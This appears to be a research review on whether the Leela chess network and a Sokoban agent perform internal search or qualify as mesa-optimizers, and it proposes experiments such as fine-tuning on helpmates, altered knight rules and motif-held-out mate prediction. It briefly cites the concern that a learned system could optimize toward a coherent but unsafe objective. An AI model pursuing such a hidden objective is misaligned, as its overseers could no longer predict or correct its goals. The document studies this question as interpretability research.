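The agent resembles a mesa-optimizer in how it handles alternatives, but the current evidence does not show that it has the explicit objective the definition requires. The study's claim to answer the question "in the affirmative" is too strong. It is also a notable change from the earlier FAR.AI paper, in which several of the same researchers doubted that the agent searched at all. The discovery of competing routes justifies part of that change, but the evidence for a value function is considerably weaker.

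The agent's behaviour would be no less purposeful if it failed the definition. Hubinger and colleagues say their main concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Nobody has made the same claim about Leela. Jenner did not expect to find a compact representation of its objective, and he and his colleagues did not look for one in their experiments. Leela could compare lines using many chess-specific rules, such as preferring those that win a queen, without having any representation of the goal of winning the game. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has a search that one could redirect by giving it a different goal.

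### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, as p.b. suggested, would be a fairly natural test, but how quickly it learned would not settle the disagreement. Even a network that looks ahead might learn slowly, because it would have to change its predictions about every reply. It would be more informative to check whether L12H12 and the piece movement heads had taken on the same roles in the helpmate lines.

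Cruz proposes testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, such as a knight that moves three squares and one instead of two and one. A network with a general procedure should have to learn the new movement only once to use it in forks, sacrifices and mates, while a network that relied on separate patterns would have to relearn each of these. The experimenter would have to account for Leela's input, which lists the squares that ordinary pieces can reach from each square.

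The most precise proposal came up in the exchange between p.b. and Jenner. An experimenter would train a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The training data for mate prediction would leave out one tactical motif, but the data for choosing moves would include it. The network would then learn to play the combination without learning that it leads to mate.

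If the network looks ahead, it should follow the moves it would play, recognise the final position as mate and predict correctly. p.b. expects it to fail almost every time. Jenner expects it to succeed if the motif is very narrow, but is much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. The test is useful because they disagree about the result in advance. Success would still be open to interpretation. Both outputs would share most of the network, so the mate prediction might succeed because the missing motif had internal features in common with other mates. Jenner makes the related point that the prediction is less likely to generalise if the two outputs share less computation.

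No one appears to have published results from any of these experiments. The closest work is on a different chess transformer that could solve puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, such as three white queens. But the researchers did not exclude a tactical motif from its training data or test whether the network represented future moves. p.b. thinks a clear answer for Leela would need either control over its training data or much better methods for interpreting networks.

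Progress may be easier in Sokoban, where researchers can already follow individual routes through the weights. They could build levels in which one box has two equally short routes, one of which would block a second box. If the agent avoids the blocking route, they could cut the connections that carry information about the second box and see whether the preference disappears. The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues already show that a planned path can change what the agent does with a box elsewhere, but no one has traced that effect through the weights. Tracing it would show whether the network predicts that the corridor will be blocked or applies a simpler rule about paths that cross.
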